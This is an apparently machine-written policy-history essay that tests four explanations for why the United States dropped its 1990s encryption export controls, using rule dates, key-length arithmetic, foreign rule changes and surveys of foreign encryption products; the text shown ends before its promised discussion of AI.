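# Why the United States dropped its 1990s encryption export controls: unenforceability or modest harm, and what the answer means for AI

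## What the controls were, and what it would mean for one cause to be decisive

Encryption scrambles a message with a secret value, the key, so that only someone with the right key can read it. For about fifty years after the Second World War, the United States restricted the export of encryption equipment, and later of encryption software, to keep foreign governments, terrorists and criminals from hiding their communications. On 16 September 1999 the Clinton administration announced that it would lift most of these restrictions, and the new rules took effect on 14 January 2000.

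Participants in the dispute and later writers explain the reversal in four ways: code spread abroad regardless of the rules, the software industry lobbied against a policy that cost it sales, judges began to treat code as speech, and the harm was too modest to justify the burden of the controls. These explanations are often combined but need to be separated, because a control that was dropped because it could not be enforced is a worse sign for limits on AI models than one that was dropped because the danger was small.

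### Short keys, and who wanted them

A computer holds a message as a string of ones and zeroes. An encryption program alters the string according to a formula, called the algorithm, and a key determines which alterations it makes. An eavesdropper without the key can still try every possible key until one produces readable text, so the defence is to have too many keys to try. Each added bit (binary digit) doubles the number of keys, so a key of *n* bits has 2^*n* possible values. That is about 1.1 trillion for 40 bits and about 72 quadrillion for 56 bits, which is 2^16, or 65,536, times as many. The U.S. House of Representatives' *House Report 106-117*, on a 1999 bill to loosen the controls, warns that a 40-bit key is not merely 3.2 times weaker than a 128-bit one.

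This kind of search found a 40-bit key in 3.5 hours in January 1997, according to *Encryption Technology*, the Congressional Research Service's 2001 history of the debate. At the same speed, a 56-bit key would take about 26 years and a 128-bit key about 10^23 years. An attacker with a few thousand times the equipment could cut the 26 years to days, but no budget would make the 128-bit search practical. These figures assume a well-designed algorithm, because faster methods can break a bad one however long the key.

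The National Security Agency (NSA), the part of the Defense Department that intercepts foreign communications, had reason to prefer short keys abroad because they made encrypted messages easier to read. Its deputy director told a House panel in March 1999 that the agency intercepted its adversaries' encrypted signals, unscrambled them and turned them into reports for policymakers and commanders (testimony excerpted in the USIS Washington File's *NSA Official on Encryption Export Control Legislation*, 1999). Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, give a less obvious reason. Whitfield Diffie is one of the inventors of the public-key cryptography that protects internet commerce, and both authors worked for a computer maker and favoured freer exports. They explain that interception equipment must select which messages to record within a fraction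 of a second. When few people encrypt, the equipment can pick out encrypted messages and record them, but when many people do, even weakly, the recordings fill the disks and the sorting breaks down. On this account, the NSA benefited from encryption abroad being rare as well as weak, so widespread 40-bit encryption would also have hurt it, even though a personal computer could break any one such message in about a month in 1992.

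Police have the narrower aim of reading a particular suspect's messages or files, usually under a court order, and soon enough to act on them. *Summary of Testimony of Robert S. Litt* (Litt, 1997), which gives the Justice Department's position, supported strong encryption in general but called its widespread use, without some means of access for police, a serious threat to public safety. The administration favoured key escrow, which it later renamed key recovery. Under this system, a third party holds a copy of the key, and officials with a court order can get it.

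Of the two needs, law enforcement got far more public attention than foreign intelligence. The Congressional Research Service's *The Encryption Debate*, written while the controls were still in force, contrasts the FBI director's forceful public case with how little anyone had said about foreign intelligence. Diffie and Landau write that most American interception targeted foreign countries, many of them friendly, and that the government could not comfortably say so in public, so it talked about terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles instead. If they are right, the public argument over harm was largely about the smaller part of that harm.

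### Two lists and a licence

An export control is a rule that requires government permission before a product, software or technical data goes to foreigners. In the United States, the State Department ran the Munitions List, for military items, and the Commerce Department ran the Commerce Control List, for items with both civilian and military uses. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* traces the lists to separate statutes, the Arms Export Control Act and the looser Export Administration Act. Encryption was on the Munitions List until the end of 1996, when most commercial encryption products moved to the Commerce list.

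Exporters of products on the Munitions List needed a licence for each sale, naming the product and the actual customer. Diffie and Landau give two reasons this was close to unworkable for ordinary commerce. Approval took weeks or months, often longer than a business allows for buying even a large system, and manufacturers sell through resellers, who may not know the final buyer or may not want to reveal who it is. Under the law, officials also barred any export they judged militarily imprudent, whether or not the customer could get the same thing elsewhere.

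The government rarely refused licences outright, at least by the end. The *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000) from the Bureau of Export Administration, the Commerce office that issued the licences, records 1,749 applications for encryption items in fiscal 1999. The office approved 1,517 (worth about $3.7 billion), denied 20 (about $13 million) and returned 212 without a decision. A refusal rate near one per cent suggests that the controls had most of their effect before firms applied, by leading them to weaken products or never offer them abroad at all.

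The controls also affected encryption at home. American law put no limit on the encryption that Americans could use or import, but a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad and rarely built a strong version for the home market alone. Diffie and Landau give several reasons. Security has to be part of a product's design from the start, two versions cost more than one and must still work together, and foreign customers can see that they are getting the worse version. So most firms built a single product to the export standard. Some large companies did make separate versions, and *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston 2015), a history of the dispute from the think tank New America, describes the "export-grade" editions that resulted. The export controls therefore let the administration influence what Americans used without asking Congress for a domestic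 law that it doubted would pass.

The United States eased its controls between 1992 and 2000. In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, a leading maker of cryptographic software, agreed on quick export approval for products that used approved algorithms and keys of no more than 40 bits. The government refused most applications to export products with longer keys, but was more lenient for uses such as banking. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), the rule of 14 January 2000, let firms sell products of any key length to any non-government buyer, in most cases after a one-time technical review, and sell retail products to governments as well. The embargo remained on seven states that Washington listed as supporters of terrorism (Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria), and firms still needed a licence to sell non-retail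 products to foreign governments.

### The candidate causes

One argument is that the controls had stopped working because code had spread. Diffie and Landau emphasize the internet and open-source software, whose source code is freely shared. The export rules assumed a finished product with an identifiable manufacturer who could apply for a licence and be held responsible for breaking its terms. Loose groups of programmers in several countries had no such manufacturer. If an American company shipped an open-source operating system with the encryption removed, foreign programmers could put it back.

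One explanation is commercial and political pressure from industry. Software and hardware firms said they were losing sales, formed coalitions with privacy groups, and found sponsors in Congress for bills that would have taken the decision away from the administration. One of these bills, the Security and Freedom through Encryption (SAFE) Act, was on its way to the House floor when the administration announced its reversal.

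The court rulings concerned source code. If a program's text is speech, a rule requiring its author to get a licence before publishing it online looks like a prior restraint, a government bar on speech before publication, which American courts rarely allow. Judges disagreed about this argument.

The remaining explanation is that strong encryption in foreign hands did only modest harm, meaning either that it hindered the police and the NSA less than they had warned, or that the harm was smaller than the benefit to everyone the encryption protected. A National Research Council panel came to roughly this view in 1996, when it concluded that the advantages of wider use outweighed the disadvantages.

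A cause was decisive if the controls would have survived the period without it, with the other causes unchanged. This is a stricter standard than having mattered, which is all that most accounts of 1999 establish. More than one cause can meet the stricter standard, or none. If officials would have kept the controls against the lobbying alone, and against the spread of code alone, but not against both, then both were decisive. If either alone would have ended the controls, neither was decisive, because removing one would have left the other to end them.

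### What "unenforceable" can mean

Enforceability is how far a control prevents the spread it targets, and the word covers at least four different things.

In one sense, a control is enforceable if it keeps strong encryption from determined users, such as a drug cartel or a foreign ministry. Critics of the export rules usually meant enforceability in this sense, which made their case easier to argue. The Congressional Research Service records their point that a cartel could develop its own encryption.

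It can mean stopping mass-market products, which firms sell or give away widely without tailoring them to each buyer. The question is then whether software that millions of people install without thinking about encryption comes with strong encryption switched on. Defenders of the controls relied on this meaning. They pointed out that criminals had kept using telephones for decades, though everyone knew police could tap them, because telephones were available and cheap. They also argued that a cartel with excellent private codes would still have to deal with banks and airlines that used ordinary systems.

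Enforcing the controls can mean binding foreign suppliers. American law could restrain an American firm, but a Swiss firm selling its own product answered to the Swiss government, so the control worked only if that government imposed a similar one. The main instrument for coordinating such controls was the Wassenaar Arrangement, which had 33 member states in 1998. Its members agree on common control lists, and each decides how to apply them.

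It can also mean surviving in court. This sense differs in kind from the others because a judge can decide whether the government may require a licence for speech without knowing whether the licence works, so even a perfectly effective control can be struck down.

People in the 1990s who seemed to disagree about whether the controls worked often meant different things by it. Alan Davidson, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told Congress that criminals, terrorist organisations and rogue governments already had the strongest encryption, while law-abiding people still lacked it in the mass-market products they used. He meant this as proof that the controls had failed, and it did show that they had failed to stop determined users. But his testimony also implies that they were keeping strong encryption out of mass-market products, which would have helped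 an agency that sorted millions of messages a day.

### A test for whether a control is worth keeping

A leaky control can still be worth having, and a tight one can be a waste. A simple inequality keeps the considerations apart. A control is worth keeping when

*s* × *H* > *C*

where *H* is the harm that uncontrolled spread would do, *s* is the share of that harm the control prevents, and *C* is what the control costs in sales, security and liberty.

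Delay counts towards *s*. Suppose that, without controls, strong encryption would reach everyone at once and do 10 units of harm a year for ten years, so that *H* is 100. A control that holds it back for three years prevents 30 units, so *s* is 0.3, even though everyone has the product by the end. Kehl and colleagues describe delay as a large part of what officials hoped for. On that view, a survey that found strong foreign products on sale would not by itself have shown that the policy had failed.

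*s* is also a share of harm, not a share of copies. If nearly all the harm came from a few hundred terrorists who could write their own software, a control that kept strong encryption out of 95 per cent of the world's computers would have an *s* close to zero. If the harm came from the general growth in encrypted traffic that Diffie and Landau describe, the same control would have an *s* close to one. The police case and the intelligence case therefore imply different values of *s* for the same rules.

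Rearranged, the test is whether *s* exceeds *C*/*H*. If *C* is 5 and *H* is 100, a control breaks even by preventing a twentieth of the harm, but if *H* is only 10, it must prevent half. Nobody in the 1990s had numbers like these for encryption, and the inequality is here only to show which quantity an argument is about.

*C* had several parts, and it was growing. One part was lost foreign sales. American firms had almost no foreign market to lose in 1950, but by the 1990s most potential customers were abroad. Another part was weaker security, which affected Americans too, including the government, which wanted to buy cheap off-the-shelf products and found their encryption weak. Some of this harm surfaced only in 2015, when researchers found that attackers could force browsers and servers to use the short export-grade keys of the 1990s, which some software still accepted, and so read traffic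 that users believed was secure. Kehl and colleagues trace two such attacks, FREAK and Logjam, directly to the split between domestic and export versions.

The law treated *s* inconsistently. It was not a factor in decisions under the Munitions List. Under the Export Administration Act (U.S. Code, *Title 50, Appendix—War and National Defense*), the President could impose or extend a foreign-policy control only after determining that it was likely to achieve its purpose, taking into account what other countries could supply. Moving encryption to the Commerce list in 1996 should have made that question relevant, but Clinton's executive order, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996), removed much of it. The order declared that exports could do harm even where comparable foreign products existed, and that the facts about foreign supply were too secret for public disclosure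 or judicial review. It also exempted encryption from the Act's foreign-availability rules. In the terms of the test, the President was asserting that *s* × *H* stayed large even when the control leaked.

### What each explanation predicts

The candidate causes act on different parts of the inequality. The spread of encryption code lowers *s*. Industry complained about *C*, but lobbying can also bring down a control that passes the test, because a politician facing an election does not weigh costs as an economist would. A court that strikes down a rule sets *s* to zero for whatever the ruling covers, however large *H* is. Under the modest-harm explanation, *H* was small. If officials responded to one of these causes more than to the others, their beliefs and the order in which they made concessions should show it.

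| If this was decisive | Officials should have believed | They should have given up | They should have kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of code | The controls had become futile | Whatever leaked: free source code, downloads, products with foreign equivalents | Controls that still held |
| Industry pressure | The controls worked, at too high a commercial or political price | Limits on the products and customers that earned the most | Limits that cost firms little business |
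| Court rulings | Judges were about to strike the rules down | Limits on publishing source code | Licences for finished commercial products |
| Modest harm | Strong encryption did little damage in most hands | Limits on sales to ordinary people and companies | Limits where harm was greatest, even leaky ones |

The column on beliefs looks like the easiest to check, and the official record seems at first to rule out the spread of code as the decisive cause, because officials did not sound as if they thought the controls were futile. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption (Section 742.15)*, a chapter in a 1999 report to Congress, contains the Commerce Secretary's determination that the United States could enforce the controls effectively. A year later, with the relaxation already announced, the same office still wrote that the controls "can be very effective". According to Nextgov's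 *DOD* (1999), the deputy secretary of defense and the NSA's deputy director warned at a House hearing in July 1999, two months before the reversal, that the SAFE Act could help terrorists.

But the statute made a finding of likely success a condition of extending the controls, so Commerce could hardly have reported anything else while it meant to keep any of them. The 1999 edition included a separate finding on enforcement and disputed at length that foreign encryption was widely available. The 2000 edition dropped the enforcement finding and replaced the rebuttal with an acknowledgement that the use and development of encryption overseas were growing. What officials wrote under a legal duty is weak evidence of what they believed, and the change between the two years may be more informative than either text.

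The concessions are harder to interpret than the table suggests, because the explanations from leakage and from harm often predict the same rule. The January 2000 rule kept the licence for non-retail sales to foreign governments. That fits modest harm, since national communication systems were the NSA's main target. It fits the spread of code equally well, because large systems that a vendor configures and supports for one government customer are few, visible and easy to license, so that control did not leak. The most useful cases are those where the two explanations predict different rules. The embargo still barred the sale of a retail program to a buyer in Iran, although anyone could carry the program across a border. This favours the explanation from harm, though a general embargo on seven small markets also cost industry almost nothing. For free source code on a public website, the rule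 stated that posting the code did not amount to knowingly exporting it to a forbidden country, even though anyone in that country could download it. Officials gave way where the control leaked most, but that was also where the courts were most likely to rule against them.

### One fact behind several causes

Industry's main complaint was that American firms lost sales when foreign customers could buy strong encryption from someone else. The claim that customers could do so also made the controls look unenforceable. CCIA, a computer industry association, warned in 1999 that the policy was strengthening foreign rivals and that expertise would follow the business abroad. A bill before the U.S. Senate that year proposed letting American firms export strong products immediately wherever foreign products of the same strength were generally available.

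A bank in Frankfurt, for example, might want 128-bit encryption, which American firms may not sell. If nobody else offers it, the bank buys the weak American product. The American firm keeps the sale and the NSA keeps its access, so *C* is low and *s* is high. If a Swiss firm offers it, the bank buys the Swiss product. The American firm loses the sale, perhaps of a whole computer system in which encryption was a small part, and the NSA loses the traffic, so *C* rises and *s* falls. Evidence of foreign supply therefore supports both explanations, and an official who says the policy changed because of "market realities" could mean either.

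The administration understood the link, which is why its 1999 report answered both claims in one passage, arguing that foreign encryption was less available than critics said and that American dominance was not seriously threatened. The same passage contains the best way to separate the two claims. It notes that few customers evaluate a product's cryptographic quality before buying, and that they choose by price, features and advertised strength. A foreign product that advertised 128-bit encryption but implemented it badly could therefore take a sale from an American firm and still leave the NSA able to read the messages. To the extent that this happened, the controls cost American firms sales while still preserving the NSA's access, and the lobbying against them had a basis that did not depend on their being unenforceable. How often it happened depends on how good the foreign products were.

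The modest-harm explanation also overlaps with the spread of code. Someone who says that freeing exports would do little damage may mean that strong encryption is not very dangerous, which is a claim about *H*, or that the dangerous people already have it, so lifting the control changes nothing, which is a claim about *s*. Both claims lead to the same recommendation in 1999, but they lead to opposite ones for a technology that is far more dangerous and just as hard to contain.

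## The order in which the rules changed, in the United States and abroad

The dates of the rules help test the four explanations without relying on what anyone said about motives, because whatever caused a rule change must have happened before it or been foreseeable to officials at the time. The rule texts also show what the government asked for in return for each concession and what it refused to give up.

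### Short keys and the Clipper chip, 1992 to 1994

Some officials thought the controls were unenforceable eight years before the reversal. In 1991 the committee through which Western allies coordinated their Cold War embargo exempted mass-market encryption software from one of its lists. In January 1992 the State Department, which administered the control, proposed moving such software to the Commerce list because its officials believed that nobody could control products so widely available. The Defense Department refused, the NSA appealed to a senior State Department official, and the software stayed under State Department control.

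A bill in Congress had more effect. Representative Mel Levine of California proposed lifting export controls on any commercially available encryption program. According to Reason's *Code Words* (1992), the NSA then agreed to the 40-bit compromise with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, on 17 July 1992. The deal covered only two algorithms, both belonging to RSA Data Security. The State Department continued to bar mass-market exports of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the government's own published algorithm, which has a 56-bit key.

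Garfinkel's *NSA allows encryption* gives estimates from the time of how much protection this allowed. A computer running 100 million instructions a second would need a year to break one message, longer than the month Diffie and Landau give for a personal computer. An executive at the computer maker NeXT said a few hundred of its workstations could do it in a day. American firms could now advertise encryption abroad, though the NSA could still read any messages it chose to.

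The Clinton administration then tried to spread strong encryption that the government could unlock. On 16 April 1993 the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) announced a "voluntary program" for secure telephone calls, built around a device called the Clipper chip. The chip used a secret algorithm designed by the NSA. The government split each chip's unique key in two, and agencies in the Commerce Department and the Treasury would each hold half, so that neither could decrypt calls alone. During a call the chip sent data from which anyone with both halves could work out the key for that call. Police with legal authority could ask for the halves.

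The NSA had offered this technique to the government's standards institute in 1990. The institute turned it down because it wanted a public algorithm that would also run as software. Three years later the White House ordered the institute to write the standard and used the government's buying power to create a market for the devices. A White House (1993) directive told the Attorney General to buy them with money from the Justice Department's forfeiture fund. In February 1994, after a review, the White House's *Statement of the Press Secretary* (1994) confirmed the policy. Industry objected above all to government agencies holding the keys, and in July 1994 the administration agreed to work on a scheme for data in which private firms would hold them, according to the Congressional Research Service. The 40-bit export limit stayed in place throughout.

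### The two-year bargain, 1996 to 1998

On 1 October 1996 Vice President Gore announced that firms could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop products with key recovery. Products that already had key recovery could use keys of any length. At the start of 1999 the two-year period would end, and firms would again need key recovery to export 56-bit products.

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), the rule of 30 December, set out how firms could get export permission in return for working on key recovery. A firm had to file a plan for developing or marketing recoverable products, and the Bureau would judge it on factors such as the scale of the firm's research and how soon it would name someone to hold the keys. Permission lapsed every six months unless the firm had met its milestones. The export controls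 still limited what foreigners could buy, but by then they also gave the government something to trade for key recovery, which it had no law to require.

The same rule carried out the move to the Commerce list, while the State Department's *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996) left only items designed or adapted for military use under that department's control. Seventeen days earlier, a rule on key-escrow products in the Federal Register (1996), the government's daily record of regulations, had kept controls even on escrow software that anyone could obtain freely. The move loosened controls less than it appeared to, because the Justice Department gained a role in reviewing licences, and foreign products that contained a small amount of American encryption lost the exemption that other goods enjoyed. The controls did not cover a printed book of source code, but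 they did cover the same code on a diskette.

The rule also repeated the President's statement that the government controlled encryption software because of what it could do on a computer, not because of any information it conveyed. This wording reads like a reply to a federal judge's April 1996 ruling that source code was speech. It suggests that the courts influenced how officials justified the controls well before they influenced what the controls covered.

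The move from 40 to 56 bits was a real loss to an agency that wanted to read messages in bulk. If computers doubled in power every eighteen months, four extra bits would have kept pace with them from 1992 to 1998, but the rules added sixteen. A government could still read the particular messages it cared about, however. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, showed for less than $250,000 that searching for a 56-bit key was practical, and a government could spend much more.

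Financial firms got looser rules than other customers. The Bureau of Export Administration records that from May 1997 banks could give customers worldwide home-banking software with keys of any length, and that guidelines finished in July 1998 covered the world's 100 largest banks and almost 70 per cent of its financial institutions. The rule that carried out those guidelines took effect on 22 September 1998 (Bureau of Export Administration, 1998).

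By then Gore had dropped the main condition of the bargain, announcing on 16 September 1998 that firms could export 56-bit products to all but seven states without promising key recovery. The detailed rule appeared in the Federal Register (1998) on 31 December, the last day of the two-year window. It also allowed encryption of any key length for the foreign subsidiaries of American companies, and for insurers, health organisations and online merchants in a list of approved countries. The exceptions were narrow. Foreign drug and biochemical makers did not count as health organisations, nor did military medical bodies. Online merchants could use the products for orders and payments but not for general messaging.

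These concessions are hard to explain by leakage. In 1998 the government allowed strong encryption for hospitals and insurers, which are easy to identify and license, but kept the 56-bit limit on software sold in shops, whose buyers are not. Officials relaxed the rules for the customers who mattered least to intelligence. Banks, for example, keep records that police can obtain by court order without breaking any code. The 1998 changes fit a government that still believed in its controls and was loosening them where the harm was small. They also fit industry pressure, since American firms badly wanted to sell to banks and online shops.

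### Governments abroad

Key recovery needed other countries' cooperation, because a customer who disliked it could buy from a country that did not require it. In 1997 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a body of mostly rich democracies, issued guidelines under which national policies "may allow lawful access" to messages or keys. This wording left the choice to each government. In October 1997 the European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU), published a paper that the Congressional Research Service describes as expressing strong reservations about regulating encryption, for example through key recovery. The United States dropped its requirement for key-recovery plans eleven months later.

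American diplomats did better on export limits. In December 1998 the Wassenaar states agreed to lift export controls on mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits, other encryption products with keys of up to 56 bits, and certain products that only manage keys. These limits were looser than the American rules of the time, but the agreement also ended the exemption for mass-market encryption software under the group's general rule for software. Other members were now supposed to control products with keys above 64 bits that many of them had let companies export freely.

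If the main weakness of the controls had been that they did not bind foreign suppliers, they should have been safer in 1999 than in 1997. But the agreement let each member decide how to apply the limits, and over the following months some members showed little desire to apply them. France had restricted encryption at home more tightly than other Western democracies, but in January 1999 its prime minister, Lionel Jospin, announced that people there could freely use keys of up to 128 bits. Canada, Finland, Germany and Taiwan also relaxed or abandoned plans for key recovery after 1997.

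European suspicion of American eavesdropping grew in the same period. Reports to the European Parliament in 1998 and 1999 described Echelon, a system the United States and four English-speaking allies used to intercept international communications. The controversy gave Europeans a reason to want encryption that the United States could not read. It came too late to explain the Commission's paper of October 1997, but it may have reinforced the French change and made later cooperation with Washington harder to defend.

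The clearest case of foreign influence came in 2000. In the preamble to its January rule, the Bureau of Export Administration noted companies' worry that the EU might let encryption move freely among its members and certain other countries. The bureau promised to ensure that American exporters were not disadvantaged if that happened. The EU adopted such a regulation in June. On 17 July the administration announced that American firms could sell encryption to any buyer, including governments, in the fifteen EU states and eight other countries, among them Japan, Australia and Poland.

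The Federal Register (2000) published the details on 19 October. Firms could ship any encryption product except code-breaking tools to those 23 countries as soon as they had filed for review, with no thirty-day wait. The rule also exempted consumer goods with short-range wireless encryption, including refrigerators and washing machines, from prior review.

This step shows the effect of Europe's looser rules more clearly than any other. American firms sold so few large systems to European ministries that officials could have kept licensing the sales. By Diffie and Landau's account, friendly governments were also intelligence targets. The government could enforce the licence requirement against American sellers, and the requirement was useful to the NSA, but the government dropped it within weeks because European sellers no longer faced a similar rule.

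### What the January 2000 rule kept

In September 1999 the government had announced that it would keep a technical review before sale, reporting after export, and a way to examine sales to foreign governments. The Bureau of Export Administration implemented these through the following controls.

| Control | What it covered | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Technical review | Most finished products, before export | Free source code; exports to American firms' foreign subsidiaries |
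| Reports to the government, usually twice a year | Buyers or distributors and quantities, for stronger products | Sales to individual consumers; free downloads; keys of up to 64 bits; many banking uses |
| Licence for sales to foreign governments | Products that did not count as retail, and services run specially for governments | Retail products of any key length |
| Limits on network infrastructure | High-end routers and switches, which could not count as retail; sales to telephone and internet companies required a report by the time of export | Other private buyers, who could have them after review |
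| Ban on seven states | All encryption products | Source code on public websites |
| Licence for "open cryptographic interfaces" | Products into which a customer could plug encryption of its own | Free source code; American firms' foreign subsidiaries |

The review had little power to stop a sale to a private buyer. Sellers could ship thirty days after filing unless they heard otherwise, and officials wrote that the process was for classifying products, not for delaying or denying sales. But the review did give the government information. A seller had to describe every algorithm and key length and how the product treated data before and after encrypting it, and in some cases had to provide the source code. A copy went to an address at Fort Meade, Maryland, where the NSA has its headquarters. Knowing how a product worked was useful to an agency looking for ways around encryption, even when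 the key was too long to guess. The paperwork also barely shrank. The government expected one of its two encryption filing requirements to take 692 hours a year instead of 703, though it cut the other by 200 hours.

A comparison within the rule helps separate harm from ease of enforcement. A foreign ministry could buy a 128-bit retail program without a licence, but a customised system of the same strength required one. The buyer and key length were the same, but the retail sale was harder to track, since the definition of retail depended on whether the public could generally buy the product and whether it needed substantial support from the seller. The distinction matches ease of enforcement, although it also gave firms the sales they cared about most.

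The other comparison is between buyers of the same product. A company could export a high-end router to a private telephone company abroad after a review, with a report, but needed a licence to export the same machine to a government ministry. A seller of such equipment knows its customer in either case, so the control was equally enforceable, and the difference in treatment followed the potential harm. The rule's definition of government buyers left out banks, schools, civil hospitals and telephone companies but included state bodies that made arms. Officials also said that they might look favourably on licences for civil uses such as pensions and tax collection.

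The surviving controls therefore reflect both harm and ease of enforcement. The licence for open interfaces protected the review, because customers could otherwise add any encryption they wanted through the interface. Enforcement of the government licence was weak for downloads, however. Sellers had to check whether the requesting computer had an address such as ".gov" or ".mil", make the buyer confirm that the software was not for a government, and warn that it was subject to export rules. A ministry official with a commercial internet account could pass these checks by lying.

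### What the dates can and cannot rule out

Bills in Congress came before several of the American concessions. Levine's bill preceded the 1992 deal, and Gore claimed in his 1996 announcement to be addressing many of the objectives of pending legislation. In 1999 five committee versions of the SAFE Act reached the House Rules Committee on 23 July, and the administration reversed its policy 55 days later. But bills were before Congress in most years, including 1997, when two House committees rewrote an earlier SAFE Act to keep or tighten the controls. A pending bill seems to have mattered when it had a chance of passing, which is hard to judge from the date it was introduced.

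Court rulings explain the timing less well. The government won a case in July 1998 and still relaxed the rules that September, so a recent defeat cannot have prompted that change. An appeals court ruled for the mathematician Daniel Bernstein in May 1999, four months before the government reversed its policy. But the Congressional Research Service reports that an early draft of the new rules lacked the exemption for free source code, the part that bore most directly on his case. Officials added it after industry and privacy groups complained. If the ruling had driven the reversal, the draft should have included that exemption. The ruling may still explain why officials gave way on source code by January 2000.

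Encryption programs leaked abroad steadily through the decade, which can explain why the controls eventually fell but not why they fell in 1999 rather than 1996. The dates also do not suggest that officials had come to see the harm as trivial. Five days after the September 1999 announcement, Clinton sent Congress a proposal to protect police access to keys held by third parties and to give the FBI $80 million over four years for a technical centre to deal with encryption. A government that expected no harm would not have asked for the money, but one that thought it could manage the harm by other means might have.

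The order of events suggests that the failure of key recovery, which the four explanations leave out, was a cause. From 1996 the administration used export permission mainly as a bargaining chip, and by September 1998 it had stopped asking for most of what it wanted in exchange. The remaining key limits annoyed industry and no longer helped bring about a system the government could unlock. A year to the day later, the administration dropped those limits too. The timing also leaves open a more mundane possibility, that officials were following a yearly policy cycle and would have announced something in September 1999 whatever had happened over the summer.

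France and Germany moved towards freer encryption at about the same time as the United States, without a First Amendment or a SAFE Act, so liberalization in general cannot have required American courts or lobbying. But France and Germany had smaller interception programmes to protect, and after the Echelon revelations they had a motive to shield their citizens from foreign interception. The comparison therefore does not establish that Washington would have done the same without pressure at home.

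An event that came after the rules changed could still have influenced the change, because officials can act on what they expect. The EU made its decision five months after the January 2000 rule, but US officials had already written the prospect of it into that rule. They could also have reacted in 1999 to the prospect of a House vote that never took place, or to a court defeat they feared. Several pressures also came almost together in the spring and summer of 1999. The appeals court ruled in May, the SAFE Act had advanced through committee by July, and controls abroad loosened further. The dates therefore cannot show which of these pressures the controls could have survived.

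## Surveys of foreign products and the spread of code online

If the spread of code had made the controls futile by 1999, foreigners must already have been able to get strong encryption elsewhere. From 1993, industry groups and academics tried to show this by counting the encryption products that foreign suppliers offered. The totals grew quickly, but they measured less than the surveys' sponsors claimed.

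### Counting products

In the early 1990s the administration argued that the controls cost American firms little because foreign competitors had few comparable products. The Software Publishers Association, the trade group behind the 40-bit deal of 1992, commissioned a survey in May 1993 to test this. In June it announced that it had found 143 foreign products and 133 American ones, and concluded that the United States no longer dominated the field (Mulivor 1993, *SPA Press Release*, posted to Cypherpunks, a mailing list for cryptography enthusiasts). Its researchers had so far examined only 80 of the foreign products, 48 of which used DES, the 56-bit government algorithm that American firms could rarely export. Fifteen of the foreign products were mass-market programs or kits using DES, but most foreign encryption still came as hardware, alone or combined with software.

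Foreign products outnumbered American ones in the counts for about four months. In October 1993, Stephen Walker gave a House subcommittee new totals of 264 foreign products and 288 American ones (Walker 1993). Walker ran a computer security firm, Trusted Information Systems, had worked for the NSA and the Defense Department, and was testifying for the association. Both totals rose because the researchers had kept searching, not because the market had doubled over the summer, so the early totals depended heavily on how long they had searched.

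Walker also explained that the team counted products that encrypted text, files or data, and left out voice and fax. It collected names from trade journals, reference guides and public requests for information, had at least two people check the product literature, and telephoned vendors when the technical claims were unclear. It also ordered and received DES products from Denmark, Germany, Israel and the United Kingdom. This small test is stronger evidence than the totals because it showed that a buyer could get from abroad what American firms could not export. Some suppliers also had wide reach, including a British company with distributors in 13 other countries.

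Walker's firm kept the survey going until December 1997, when it listed 656 foreign products and 963 American ones. Lance Hoffman of George Washington University, who had worked on it, then led an update of the foreign half. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), published on 10 June, listed 805 products from 35 countries, including Iran, one of the seven states under the American embargo. Working quickly and with limited resources, the team posted a call for information to newsgroups and mailing lists and read buyers' guides, but found most of the new products through web searches. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry lobbying group, paid for part of the work.

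At least 167 of the 805 foreign products used one of five algorithms with keys longer than 56 bits, most often Triple DES, which applies DES three times. These products mattered most for the controls of 1999. Many of the others used ordinary DES, which American firms could by then sell to all but seven countries, so those products no longer gave foreign sellers an advantage. The 167 were still plenty for a customer who wanted strong encryption. Hoffman and colleagues profiled nine foreign firms, all but one of which sold strong encryption, and their customers included large banks, carmakers, telephone companies and governments.

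The quality of the foreign products was harder to establish, because neither side in the export debate published evidence that an outsider could check. The laboratory that worked with Hoffman had bought some of the products through ordinary channels and downloaded many more. The team judged that foreign and American quality was comparable on average, but it published no scores and did not describe a test procedure. The Commerce Department maintained that American encryption was better on the whole. Henry Wolfe, who taught computer security in New Zealand, thought the controls futile. His paper for the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products*, traced the department's claim to a classified survey of 28 products. Officials had blacked out the survey's analysis of foreign systems before releasing it.

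Better evidence of foreign skill came from the American government's search for a successor to DES. Foreign teams had designed ten of the fifteen algorithms under consideration in June 1999. But a good algorithm does not guarantee a secure product, since a programmer can generate keys carelessly or leave them where an intruder can find them.

*A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) repeated the exercise during a new dispute, over whether governments should require a way into encrypted phones and messages. Bruce Schneier, an American cryptographer, opposed such requirements. The team gathered about 600 product names from readers of his blog and newsletter, and added others from Wikipedia lists, app stores and the code-sharing site GitHub. It judged the products' quality from marketing material.

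| Date of count | Foreign products | American products | Countries outside the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1993 | 143 | 133 | 18 |
| October 1993 | 264 | 288 | 21 |
| December 1997 | 656 | 963 | 29 |
| June 1999 | 805 | Not updated | 35 |
| February 2016 | 546 | 304 | 54 |

The last row shows why the number of products is a poor guide to how much encryption people use. Strong encryption was on far more computers and phones in 2016 than in 1999, yet the number of foreign products had fallen by a third. Schneier and colleagues suggest that the internet had turned many national markets into one, which needs fewer suppliers. They also treat both totals as lower bounds.

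### Pretty Good Privacy

These commercial totals excluded the best-known encryption program of the 1990s. According to Walker, the administration did not count free programs on the internet as commercial products, although anyone with a connection could download them.

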